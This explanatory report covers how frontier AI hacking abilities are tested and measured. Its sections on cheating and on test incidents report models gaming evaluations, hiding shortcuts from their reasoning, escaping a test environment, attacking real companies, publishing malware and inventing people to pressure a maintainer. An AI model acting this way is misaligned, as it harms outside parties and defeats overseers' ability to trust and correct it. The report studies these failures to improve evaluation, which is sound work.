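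Success is also easier to check. A tester can hide a piece of text on the target machine and have a program check whether the model found it, whereas the planning trials in biology and chemistry needed specialists to guess whether a plan would work. A cyber tester can also reset the target and repeat the attack as often as the budget allows. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* adds that AI training favours skills that are easy to check, such as coding, which is one reason models have become dangerous sooner in hacking than in other fields.

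*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that completing a task proves a model has an ability, but that it is unclear how well the ability carries over to other settings. In cyber, people worry about attacks on working networks that staff are defending. Most tests are easier than that, though how much easier varies widely.

### Puzzles with a hidden answer

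The simplest tests with tools are capture-the-flag challenges, which come from hacking contests. The model has to exploit a weakness in a small, self-contained system to reach hidden text, called the "flag". AISI has 95 narrow tasks in four tiers of difficulty, according to Digital Watch. They cover skills such as cryptography, attacking websites and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code).

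No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that, a year later, Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time. In a later AISI comparison, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 per cent and Mythos Preview 68.6 per cent. This 2.8-point gap doesn't show which model is better, because Mythos Preview's score differs by about four points between the two reports.

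AISI also estimates how long each task would take an expert. It timed people on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then calculates the length of task that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In February 2026 AISI estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were then well above that trend.

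The tasks are too short to measure exactly how far beyond that the models can go. The longest takes an expert about 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with a deliberately low token budget. Epoch AI describes the same problem with other cyber benchmarks, where scores near the maximum hid a large gap between GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview.

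### Flaws that nobody planted

A puzzle's author knows that a solution exists, and the model can usually assume so too. Irregular's FrontierCyber removes that assurance by using current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. The testers can verify whether the model reaches its goal, but they haven't planted a flaw or decided how the model should get there. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of the 226 challenges, and GPT-6 Astra solved 86.

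Irregular grouped the challenges by expected difficulty. Astra solved 63 per cent of the easy ones, 30 per cent of the medium ones and 39 per cent of the hard ones. Sol solved 14, 15 and 17 per cent. Both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so Irregular's ratings seem to be a poor guide to what models find difficult above the easy level. The hardest tier, where neither model solved anything, is therefore difficult to interpret. Its challenges may need abilities that the models lack, but because no flaws were planted, some targets may also have no weakness that anyone could find in the time allowed.

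Astra found a new flaw in the engine of a common browser and used it to run its own code, but Irregular had switched off one of the browser's main protections, so an attacker would need a second flaw to take over an ordinary browser. Irregular withholds the technical details of its findings because the flaws may still be present in software that people use. This is responsible, but outsiders have to take the results largely on trust until the makers have fixed their products.

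Finding a flaw is only part of an attack. The security company XBOW tested Mythos Preview separately. According to The Decoder, the model was excellent at finding vulnerabilities but only mediocre or fair on some tasks that required more judgement. A model with this profile would probably help a skilled attacker, who can supply the judgement, more than it would help a beginner.

### Two simulated networks

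A cyber range tests whether a model can combine its skills. AISI has published results on two ranges. "The Last Ones" simulates a company's network and has 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it. AISI estimates it would take a human expert 20 hours. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes the second, "Cooling Tower", as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs physical machinery.

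The model starts with access to the network, so it doesn't have to break in. A simple program, called an agent scaffold, runs the model's commands and returns the output, and nobody guides the model between steps. In its July 2026 range tests, AISI also let models download tools from the open internet, which it says was standard in its cyber testing. An attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, and AISI expects a larger budget would raise scores.

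| Model | "The Last Ones" | "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 attempts | Not completed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 (first reported as 2 of 10) | Not completed |

AISI gives partial credit by averaging the number of steps a model completes across its attempts. On "The Last Ones", which has 32 steps, the first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 and the next best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Three of Mythos Preview's ten attempts completed all 32 steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18. Most of its lead therefore came from the three complete attempts, since the other seven averaged only about two steps more than Opus 4.6.

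Step counts treat easy and hard steps alike, and one hard step can stop a model from reaching later steps it could have completed. This happened on "Cooling Tower", where the first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network. AISI noted that this did not necessarily show the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. Testers could learn more by starting some attempts at later steps.

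Ten attempts are also very few, and three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. When AISI first reported GPT-5.5's 2 of 10, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) compared it with Mythos Preview's 3 of 10 and concluded that defenders' head start was disappearing faster than expected. That may have been right, but a difference of one success doesn't show which model is better. Even the jump from 3 to 6 between the two versions of Mythos Preview could on its own be luck, though it is more convincing because the newer version also completed the second range, which no model had done before.

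The exact success rate matters less to a government that only wants to know whether the attack is possible, since one success without cheating shows that it is. An attacker can also try again. A model with a 30 per cent chance per attempt would succeed at least once in four independent attempts about 76 per cent of the time, provided the failures didn't alert anyone.

The newer Mythos Preview was a version of the same model under the same name, and AISI concludes that ability can jump without a new release. This is a serious problem for the nonprofit that received an updated model on Wednesday, because Monday's results may understate the abilities of the model the developer is about to sell. A model can also get better at hacking without being trained specifically for it. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that cyber skills increasingly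 come from general progress in programming and working independently, so a developer can't infer that a model is harmless from the purpose of its training.

AISI does not appear to have published completion rates on these two ranges for any model after GPT-5.5. Irregular's tests give some idea of what has happened since. On its ten long attack scenarios, Sol succeeded in an average of 27 per cent of attempts and Astra in 59 per cent. Astra solved nine of the ten at least once. Among open models, AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like leading closed models from four to seven months earlier. AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 and found that it trailed the leading American closed models.

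### What the ranges leave out

Both ranges lack active defenders and the security tools that companies commonly run, and the model is not penalized for setting off alerts. On a real network, defenders who notice repeated attempts to break in may block the attacker's next step or disconnect the machine. A model that completes "The Last Ones" through persistent attacks that set off many alerts would get the same score as one whose attacks would have gone unnoticed.

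AISI therefore concludes from its April results that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks without human help, once it has access. AISI can't say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones, and Irregular's results suggest some reason to doubt it. Scores rose in almost every area between Sol and Astra, but in evasion they were 51 and 52 per cent. In security, evasion usually means avoiding detection, which an undefended range doesn't test.

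Other features of the ranges make them harder than a real attack. A criminal could use a better scaffold and step in when the model got stuck, and AISI says its simple set-up understates what models can do. These differences don't neatly offset the lack of defenders, which probably matters most for well-run organisations. An undefended range may be fairly realistic for a small firm with no security staff.

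### When the model cheats

An automatic check shows that the model has the flag, but not how it got it. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published on 21 July 2026, examined how often models tried to take shortcuts. AISI counts an action as cheating if it goes outside the scope of the task or breaks an explicit rule to reach the goal in a way the task wasn't meant to allow. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive.

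All five models sometimes tried to cheat, though nobody had prompted them to. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1 per cent of cases, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines that weren't the target, or probed the testing software to see whether it would leak the answer. Cheating did not consistently rise or fall with capability, and AISI suspects that the details of a model's training matter more.

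AISI used another AI model to search the records for cheating. It adjusted this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then checked how many known examples the monitor missed. The reported cheating rates are still minimums, because the monitor can miss cheating that people haven't found either. For its published ability scores, AISI also has people review the records, and it says that to the best of its knowledge no model has cheated successfully in those results. This is reassuring about the range scores, but it relies on reviewers recognising every kind of cheating.

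Asking the models was less useful because they did not consistently admit what they had done, and described it as wrong less than half the time. They often didn't mention the shortcut in their written reasoning, and sometimes considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway. AISI had to leave GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of this part of the analysis because it didn't have full access to their reasoning.

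Cheating usually makes a score too high. If a model finds the solution on a website, the result shows only that it can search. But cheating in a hacking test can also involve real hacking. Breaking into the scoring software, for example, demonstrates a real and possibly dangerous ability, although not the one the test was meant to measure. Counting the attempt as a success would be misleading, but so could counting it as a failure, since the model might have solved the task properly if the shortcut had been closed. AISI says that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. The safest response is to close the shortcut and run the task again, but a tester with five days may not have time.

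A setup error made one of AISI's own tasks impossible. The model kept looking for a workaround and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's testing systems. The attempt triggered a security alert and failed. AISI says it could have succeeded if the systems had been less secure.

### When a test reaches real systems

Models under test reached other people's computers several times in 2026. In most of these cases nothing was keeping the model in, though news reports often call them escapes.

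During an internal OpenAI test in July, models used a previously unknown flaw to escape an environment that was supposed to be isolated, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By OpenAI's preliminary account, which CSIS summarises, they obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. CSIS also cites a timeline in which, weeks earlier, models in training had used shared infrastructure to coordinate cheating after OpenAI accidentally gave them impossible tasks. OpenAI fixed the immediate flaws and resumed training, but the models rebuilt their communication channel within days. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in. Testers usually remove such safeguards on purpose, so they have to rely on their own containment to prevent break-ins.

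Irregular's case resulted from a mistake in the set-up. OpenAI (2026) says that Irregular told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it on. The fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, and a model broke into the real site through a basic weakness. The model did not have to defeat any containment to reach the site.

Anthropic has reported four incidents of this kind, all in exercises built by one evaluation partner. In each, the model was wrongly told it had no internet access. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. The model identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, where 15 outside systems installed it. An unreleased research model also broke into outside systems, but stopped after identifying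 them as real. The fourth case, from January, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

AISI had deliberately left internet access on, according to its *Incident Report*. In late July, AISI ran 122 attempts with seven models, comparing an existing range with a new one. In ten attempts, models took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

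The models did not break out of AISI's test environment. AISI had not told them to avoid using the internet against outsiders, and in some attempts an error in the instructions made it appear that no permitted solution existed. That doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because some models did the same when they had everything they needed to solve the task.

An escape shows that a model can defeat the particular barrier it faced. If a misconfiguration had already left the internet connection open, the incident is little evidence of that ability, but it can still show how far a model will go to finish a task. Anthropic says these incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, and that the models should have behaved better even without that isolation.

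The AISI case also raises doubts about the scores themselves. One agent left public messages, accounts and other material for agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them, so the attempts were no longer independent. If one attempt succeeds with help from an earlier one, ten attempts provide less evidence than ten independent attempts would, and the usual margins of error are too narrow.

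AISI is now building tighter network controls into its ranges, adding monitoring that can block actions during a test, and checking that tasks are solvable. Some of these changes may make the ranges harder, since a model that can't freely download tools has fewer options. AISI would need to retest an older model under the new conditions before comparing new scores with those from April and May.

### What the records can show afterwards

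After an incident, an outside evaluator may have only the transcript, which records the model's outputs and commands, and logs from the machines. If the logs are complete, the evaluator can work out from these records which systems the model contacted, whether the internet connection was open, and whether the model broke through a barrier or used an existing connection. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions from the July attack, according to SC Media.

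The evaluator also needs to know how the test was set up. The SC Media piece, a commentary aimed at companies that buy such tests, recommends recording for every run the version of the environment, the network rules actually in force, the permitted targets, the model and its safeguards. Otherwise, a tester who discovers a faulty setting three months later can't easily tell which past results it affected. A written promise that the environment was isolated doesn't help, because that promise turned out to be wrong.

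Even a complete archive is hard to search. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. Its AI search had missed a set of transcripts of runs with internet access, and the company found these, including a fourth incident, only while preparing material for METR's independent review. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. This is strong evidence that such incidents were rare in its records, though it depends on how accurately an AI model reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the first pass flagged.

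Transcripts are much weaker evidence of what a model believed. In July, Anthropic said its models appeared to have attacked real targets because they thought the targets were simulated. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning that they were. Anthropic has since withdrawn that explanation and says it shouldn't have made such strong claims based on the model's statements alone.

Several experiments changed its view. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident without its context, and the copies classified 79 per cent of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, only about 1 per cent of the model's actions were followed by a clear statement from the model that the systems were real. It could recognise the evidence, but seldom did so while working on the task.

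The researchers also restarted the model partway through the incident and altered what it saw. When it was about to commit to publishing the malicious software, it said the target might be real in about 11 per cent of reruns, rising to 88 per cent when it saw stronger signs that the internet was real. It went ahead in about 45 per cent of reruns in both cases, so a false belief that it was in a simulation can't fully explain its behaviour. When the researchers added a line stating that the system was live on the public internet, the model abandoned that route every time, although in 22 per cent of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

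A reader with only the transcript could have noticed that the model kept explaining away the evidence, but could not have run these tests. Most of them require only querying the same version of the model and editing the text it sees, which is possible without the weights if the developer provides that access. Anthropic also examined the model's internal states and found only weak evidence that what they represented differed from what the model said. In this case, rerunning the model seems to have added more than looking inside it. Anthropic is cautious about both methods and still puts the most trust in written reasoning and follow-up questions, because researchers have the most experience with them.

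Written reasoning can also mislead an automatic monitor. Anthropic found that new monitors it tested, which read transcripts afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Evaluators should therefore base their account of an incident on network logs and commands wherever they can, and treat the model's explanations as leads to check.

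### From a range to a defended network

The incidents provide a little evidence about real defences. SC Media reports that two of the organisations Anthropic reached hadn't noticed the intrusion until Anthropic told them. The Hugging Face attack succeeded against a working company. But these cases came to light because the models had at least some success, and nobody chose the targets to represent networks in general, so they can't provide a success rate.

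A better test would start with one range and add defences in stages. The first version would have no monitoring, the second would have ordinary security software to detect and block suspicious activity, and the third would add a human team to respond. The attempt would end if the defenders removed the model from the network. AISI plans ranges with monitoring, detection tools and real-time response, so much of this may be possible soon. Human attackers should try the same versions, because a low score for the model means little if skilled people fail as often.

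The testers would need several models with very different scores on the undefended version, and many more than ten attempts each. To have a 90 per cent chance of telling a 30 per cent success rate from a 60 per cent one, they would need about 55 attempts per model. If the models stayed in roughly the same order as defences improved, the cheap undefended range would be useful for ranking them. If basic security software stopped every model, a high score on the undefended range would be a warning mainly for organisations without that software.

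The last comparison would use real networks, with their owners' permission, because even a defended range reflects the tester's assumptions about networks. Companies already hire people to attack their systems and report the weaknesses, and AISI plans to track how well this works with AI assistance. Testers could use each model's range score to predict how far it would get, record the prediction, then let the models attack a varied group of companies whose security staff didn't know when to expect them. A supervisor would have to approve any action that could cause damage, and network controls would keep the model inside the agreed systems. Attacking twenty companies once each would be more informative than attacking one company twenty times, because networks differ so much. If the models with the best range scores got further before anyone noticed, and about as far as the testers had predicted,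 that would be evidence, which more attempts at "The Last Ones" couldn't provide, that range scores predict performance on real networks.

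## Does a low score mean the model cannot do the task?

A model can score low because it lacks the ability, or because the tester gave it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time. Completing a cyber range without cheating does show that the model can do it, so a score is a lower limit on what the model can do. How far that limit falls below the model's real ability depends on elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform at its best, which someone planning to misuse the model will also do.

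### Instructions, tools and agent software

The simplest improvement is a better prompt, and transcripts often show what to change. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b failed at hacking tasks. It wasted time on long-running commands, gave up and guessed the answer, and dropped promising approaches. A tester who sees this can add a line about time limits or tell the model to keep working, then run the task again. If the model still gives up, the failure is more likely to be due to the model itself.

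Tools can affect a score more than wording does, depending on the subject. A web browser improved the model's biology scores substantially. On hacking tasks, a version of the model that OpenAI had trained to use the browser didn't try it 74 per cent of the time, and browsing turned up something useful only 4 per cent of the time. Testing without the browser would therefore have understated the model's ability in biology much more than in hacking.

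The program that runs the model's commands can also limit what it achieves. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and a long attack produces far more. In the AISI experiments reported in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the model summarised its earlier work whenever the running text passed 130,000 tokens. Without a method like this, a score may level off because the text no longer fits, and the tester may mistake this for a limit of the model's ability.

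AISI can't say exactly how much of its models' recent improvement comes from this kind of software. It used a simple set-up, and so did Wallace and colleagues. They cite studies in which hacking agents did better when the software helped them keep track of the job and hand parts of it to other agents.

### More attempts

A model's answers vary from run to run, so a few failures are weak evidence that it cannot do the task. If the model has a chance *p* of succeeding in each attempt, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A tester who has seen only failures can rule out any value of *p* that would have made such a run less than 5 per cent likely. Ten failures rule out values above about 26 per cent. They don't rule out a model that succeeds one time in four, which has about a 6 per cent chance of failing all ten attempts.

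The table gives the cut-off for longer runs of failures. The costs are based on $10 per attempt, roughly what AISI paid on average for hacking tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens.

| Failures in a row | Highest success rate still plausible (95% confidence) | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | $50 |
| 10 | 26% | $100 |
| 30 | 10% | $300 |
| 100 | 3% | $1,000 |
| 299 | 1% | $3,000 |

McFadyen and colleagues made five attempts per task in each test condition, enough to estimate an average over many tasks but too few to show much about any single task. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a model's success rate on a task is below 1 per cent takes 299 attempts, all of them failures. For the 71 hacking tasks in their study, that many attempts at each would cost over $200,000, and a tester with five days would run out of time before spending that much.

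Small success rates matter because an attacker can retry. A model with a 2 per cent chance per attempt has about an 87 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts if the attempts are independent. Often they aren't, because a model that starts with the wrong idea may start with it every time. An average across tasks doesn't show how much retrying would help. A 2 per cent success rate over 50 tasks could mean a 2 per cent chance at each task, or certain success at one task and no chance at the other 49. With 100 attempts per task, the overall success rate would rise to about 87 per cent in the first case and stay at 2 per cent in the second.

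Wallace and colleagues allow for this by replacing the number of attempts *k* with *k*^α, so that the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^α). When α is 1, the attempts are independent. If α were 0.7, 100 attempts would count as only about 25 independent ones, and the 87 per cent would drop to about 40. They fitted this formula to gpt-oss's results on professional-level hacking puzzles and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75 per cent of them. An attacker searching open-source code for flaws on their own machine might be able to make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably couldn't.

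The attacker also has to recognise a success. In hacking this is usually easy, because the exploit either works or doesn't. McFadyen and colleagues measured how much this feedback helps by letting models submit many answers to Humanity's Last Exam. Resubmitting raised the models' success rate by 25.2 percentage points when they were told whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when they weren't. The 9.3-point gain overstates the benefit to a real user, because it counts a question as solved if any of the answers was right, and the user wouldn't know which one to believe.

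Wallace and colleagues had several copies of gpt-oss vote on multiple-choice biology questions, and the scores didn't improve. More attempts therefore probably help an attacker less in biology than in hacking, unless the attacker can test the answers in a laboratory.

Comparisons between models also need many attempts. The two versions of Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on "The Last Ones" in three of ten and six of ten attempts. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.37 for this difference. If the two versions were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least this large more than a third of the time.

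### A larger token budget

Until late 2025, models' scores on hacking tasks usually levelled off early as the token budget grew, because the models lost track of what they had done or couldn't recover from a mistake. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported on work with Irregular in which newer models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. They solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 to 50 million tokens.

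In AISI's tests, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so later gains required more tokens. If going from 1 to 2 million tokens adds five points, going from 25 to 50 million also adds about five, but uses 25 times as many extra tokens.

McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work only at AISI, then tried large budgets on other subjects. They compared the upper end of the budgets that evaluators normally use with a larger one, and averaged the gain over six models:

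| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

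The gains in software are small partly because the usual budgets are already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 summary of this research, reports that going from 1 to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software tests by about 25 per cent. The FrontierMath result is based on only 12 problems, so its exact size is uncertain.

Hacking tasks showed some of the clearest gains from larger token budgets. On AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens, so none of those scores is the model's maximum. No model that AISI tested completed "The Last Ones" with a budget under 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded a failure for every model.

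The results at the top of that range's token budget are more mixed. In April, AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens. In McFadyen and colleagues' analysis, the newer version of the same model had roughly levelled off by that point, averaging a high number of steps but not completing the range. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had also levelled off, probably because it lacked the ability to go further. The other three models were still improving. A flat curve can therefore mean different things, and it may show only the limit of one set-up.

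*Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study from outside AISI, found that success on Cybench, a public set of hacking puzzles, rose with spending. On a defensive test in which models investigate security incidents, more expensive runs didn't reliably do better, and Claude Opus 4.8 got the top score at a lower cost. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running an exploit, and help little when feedback is weak or missing.

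It isn't clear what this implies for biology and chemistry, because none of the seven tests in McFadyen and colleagues' study covers weapons-related science. Of the two question sets without tools, Humanity's Last Exam showed a large gain and HealthBench almost none. Agent tasks such as designing DNA with software may be more like hacking tasks, since the model gets error messages and can try again. Evaluators could find out cheaply by running the existing biology tasks at several budgets.

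#### When a budget distorts a comparison

Newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so tests with a small token budget can understate progress. AISI measured the length, in human working time, of the hacking tasks that models could complete 80 per cent of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from about 40 minutes to about four hours for one recent model, and from roughly two hours to 14 hours for the best current models. Among models released over the past year, the upward trend in task length was about 60 per cent steeper at the larger budget.

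The 14-hour figure is rough because it is longer than any task in the suite as of May. AISI said then that without the 2.5 million cap, success rates were too high to calculate these lengths. AISI chose the cap to keep results comparable over time, which is reasonable for tracking a trend, but the cap makes the scores a poor guide to what an attacker with more money could do.

Testing with a small token budget also weakens the argument that a new model is safe because it scores no higher than an older one already judged acceptable, because two models can score the same at 2 million tokens and differently at 50 million. The comparison is much stronger if both models get the same large budget and the developer publishes their scores at several points up to that budget.

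Readers often can't tell whether a budget was large enough. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 sources that reported results on the five tests in the table, and 42 of them gave no token limit. Almost half didn't report how many answers the model could submit.

Irregular suggests choosing a budget by its cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Suppose 50 short attempts at $2 each produce one success, so that success costs $100. If 20 longer attempts at $10 each produce five successes, each success costs $40. Above some budget, the cost per success rises again because the extra tokens mostly go to attempts that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a good estimate of where a criminal watching costs would stop. A government worried about a well-funded attacker should test at higher budgets too, since the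 model may solve some hard tasks only at budgets where the average cost per success is higher.

### Longer tasks need more tokens

AISI looked for a way to predict how large a budget a task needs. It took 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, and compared how long each would take a skilled person with the fewest tokens any model had used to solve it. The relationship is roughly a power law:

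tokens needed = *c* × (human time)^*b*

Here *c* is a constant and *b* is between about 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long needs ten times as many tokens if *b* is 1, and about five times as many if *b* is 0.7.

If an hour-long task needs 2 million tokens, then by this formula a 20-hour task such as "The Last Ones" would need between 16 and 40 million, which fits the minimum of 30 million that AISI found. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, the model would run out on anything much longer than an hour, however capable it was. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are often the most similar to a real attack.

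AISI also illustrates the law by saying that a minute-long task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. Those figures rise faster than its formula allows, because an hour-long task should need at most about 60 times as many tokens as a minute-long one. They are best read as very loose orders of magnitude.

The formula uses only tasks that some model has solved. This leaves out any task that needed more tokens than the testers allowed, so the formula may underestimate *b*. *Think Fast* (2026) looked at the tokens models spend on reasoning and found a steeper relationship, in which models used roughly 15 times as many tokens on tasks that took humans ten times as long.

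Human time is also a poor guide to how many tokens an agent will use on an individual task. Across 500 coding tasks, *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found only a modest link between experts' difficulty ratings and agents' token use, with a rank correlation of 0.32, where 1 is a perfect match. On 6.7 per cent of the tasks that experts expected to take under 15 minutes, agents used more tokens than their average for tasks expected to take over an hour.

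These findings can be reconciled, because the coding study counted all the tokens its agents used, including on repeated and useless steps, while AISI counted only the tokens used in the success that needed the fewest. Almost all of the coding study's tasks were also under four hours, while AISI's longest took experts many hours. A tester could reasonably use the power law to decide that a 20-hour range needs tens of millions of tokens, but not to conclude that 5 million tokens were enough for a model that failed a particular task.

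### What fine-tuning adds to prompting

Some of the best evidence on how much fine-tuning could reveal comes from gpt-oss-120b. Before OpenAI published the model's weights in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues trained it to be as capable as possible in dangerous biology and in hacking. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing.

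The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without damaging its general abilities. They then trained it on biology questions while it used a web browser. On one set of long questions about creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused every time, while the trained version beat the expert baseline of about 20 per cent. The trained version still couldn't match experts at finding faults in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had built training data for that task.

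OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had already judged below its "High" threshold, scored higher than the trained model on three of OpenAI's four biology tests and one point lower on the fourth. On four tests by SecureBio, the two models scored about the same on average. The trained model also scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1, an open model, when R1 had a browser.

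The researchers trained the model on 264 hacking puzzles. Its score on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, but within the margin of error. On five small cyber ranges, every model they tested scored zero unless it got hints. They also tried copying a stronger model's successful attempts and having gpt-oss choose the best of several next steps, but neither method added more than four percentage points. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group reviewed the work and concluded that the model did not reach "High" in either area.

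Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology improvement to removing refusals and adding a browser. A tester with a helpful-only version of the model and a web tool would have both advantages without fine-tuning. These changes could do less to raise the hacking scores, because the model had never refused those tasks and the browser seldom helped. In this study, fine-tuning therefore added little to what a tester with that access could have measured.

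That conclusion may not carry over to current closed models. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on general tasks, so further training probably had less to draw out. The researchers' training sets were fairly small, and they say they may have fallen short of the model's maximum. Results from a model that scores zero on easy ranges also can't show how much training would add to one that sometimes takes over a simulated company. OpenAI also had an interest in the result because it was deciding whether to release the model.

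It is also hard to tell whether training has revealed an ability or created it. If a model learns new facts about virology from the training examples, its original score may have been accurate. Evaluators need to separate the two when they are checking whether ordinary prompting missed an ability, but not when they are assessing the danger from an attacker who has the weights, because that attacker can also train the model.

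In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that altering a model's weights or internal states can bring out suppressed abilities that prompts miss. These alterations can also help predict how well new kinds of prompt attack will work.

For a closed model, fine-tuned ability matters most if someone steals the weights or the developer sells fine-tuning to the public. A thief can train the model however they like, so tests of the fine-tuned model show how much harm a theft could do and how well the developer needs to guard the weights. An attacker who buys fine-tuning can get some of the same benefit, but the developer can screen the training examples and monitor the result, so the relevant test is what a customer could train the model to do despite those checks. If the weights are secure and the developer doesn't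 sell fine-tuning, an attacker is limited to prompts, tools and repeated attempts, and a thorough test with those methods comes much closer to measuring the real danger.

### Measuring the gap on a closed model

A developer and an outside tester could measure what fine-tuning adds today by running one closed model through the same tasks under increasingly thorough conditions. They would begin with the public version, a plain prompt and a small token budget. Next they would give a helpful-only version the best prompts, tools and software available, with several attempts and a budget large enough for scores to level off. They would then fine-tune that version on similar but harmless tasks through the developer's hosted service, and test it with the same tools and budget. Finally, the developer's staff would train a copy as intensively as OpenAI trained gpt-oss.

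The outside tester would choose the test tasks and keep them from anyone preparing training data. The gain from hosted fine-tuning over thorough prompting would show what testers miss without that service. Any further gain from the developer's own training would show what only someone with the weights could reach. To check whether training teaches the model a new ability or brings out one it already had, they could also train a copy on a few solved examples that show how to approach the tasks but contain no new subject knowledge. If this copy did nearly as well as the fully trained one, the model probably already had the ability.

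Testers would need many tasks to detect a small gap between the prompted and fine-tuned versions of a model. Suppose thorough prompting solves half the tasks, and the two versions get different results on 30 per cent. Testers would need about 300 tasks for a 90 per cent chance of detecting a ten-point gain from fine-tuning, but only about 75 for a 20-point gain. AISI's suite of 95 narrow hacking tasks would be large enough to detect a 20-point gain, but the best models now solve too many of them to leave room for improvement, so testers would need harder ones.

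They would also have to repeat the comparison on several models from different developers. If fine-tuning added about five points to each model's score, a tester who couldn't fine-tune could add five points before comparing a score with a developer's threshold. If it added two points for one model and 30 for the next, no fixed adjustment would be safe, and testers would need to fine-tune each new model themselves.

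## Telling refusal from inability

Better prompts and bigger token budgets don't help when the model refuses a task. A grading program finds no correct answer and records a failure, just as it would if the model couldn't do the task. Responses blocked by filters lower the score in the same way. SecureBio counts these blocks separately from the model's own refusals, which are harder to recognise because the model may answer part of a question and cite safety for leaving out the rest.

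### Three scores from one set of answers

Suppose a model refuses 40 of the 100 questions on a test and answers 45 of the other 60 correctly. Its score is 45 per cent if the tester counts refusals as wrong answers, but 75 per cent (45 out of 60) if the tester excludes them.

To find out what the model knows, the tester needs a version that answers everything. Suppose the developer supplies one, and it also gets 45 of the original 60 right. Its total then depends on how hard the other 40 questions are:

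| | Refused questions are harder | Equally hard | Easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers among the 40 | 10 | 30 | 36 |
| Score on all 100 questions | 55% | 75% | 81% |
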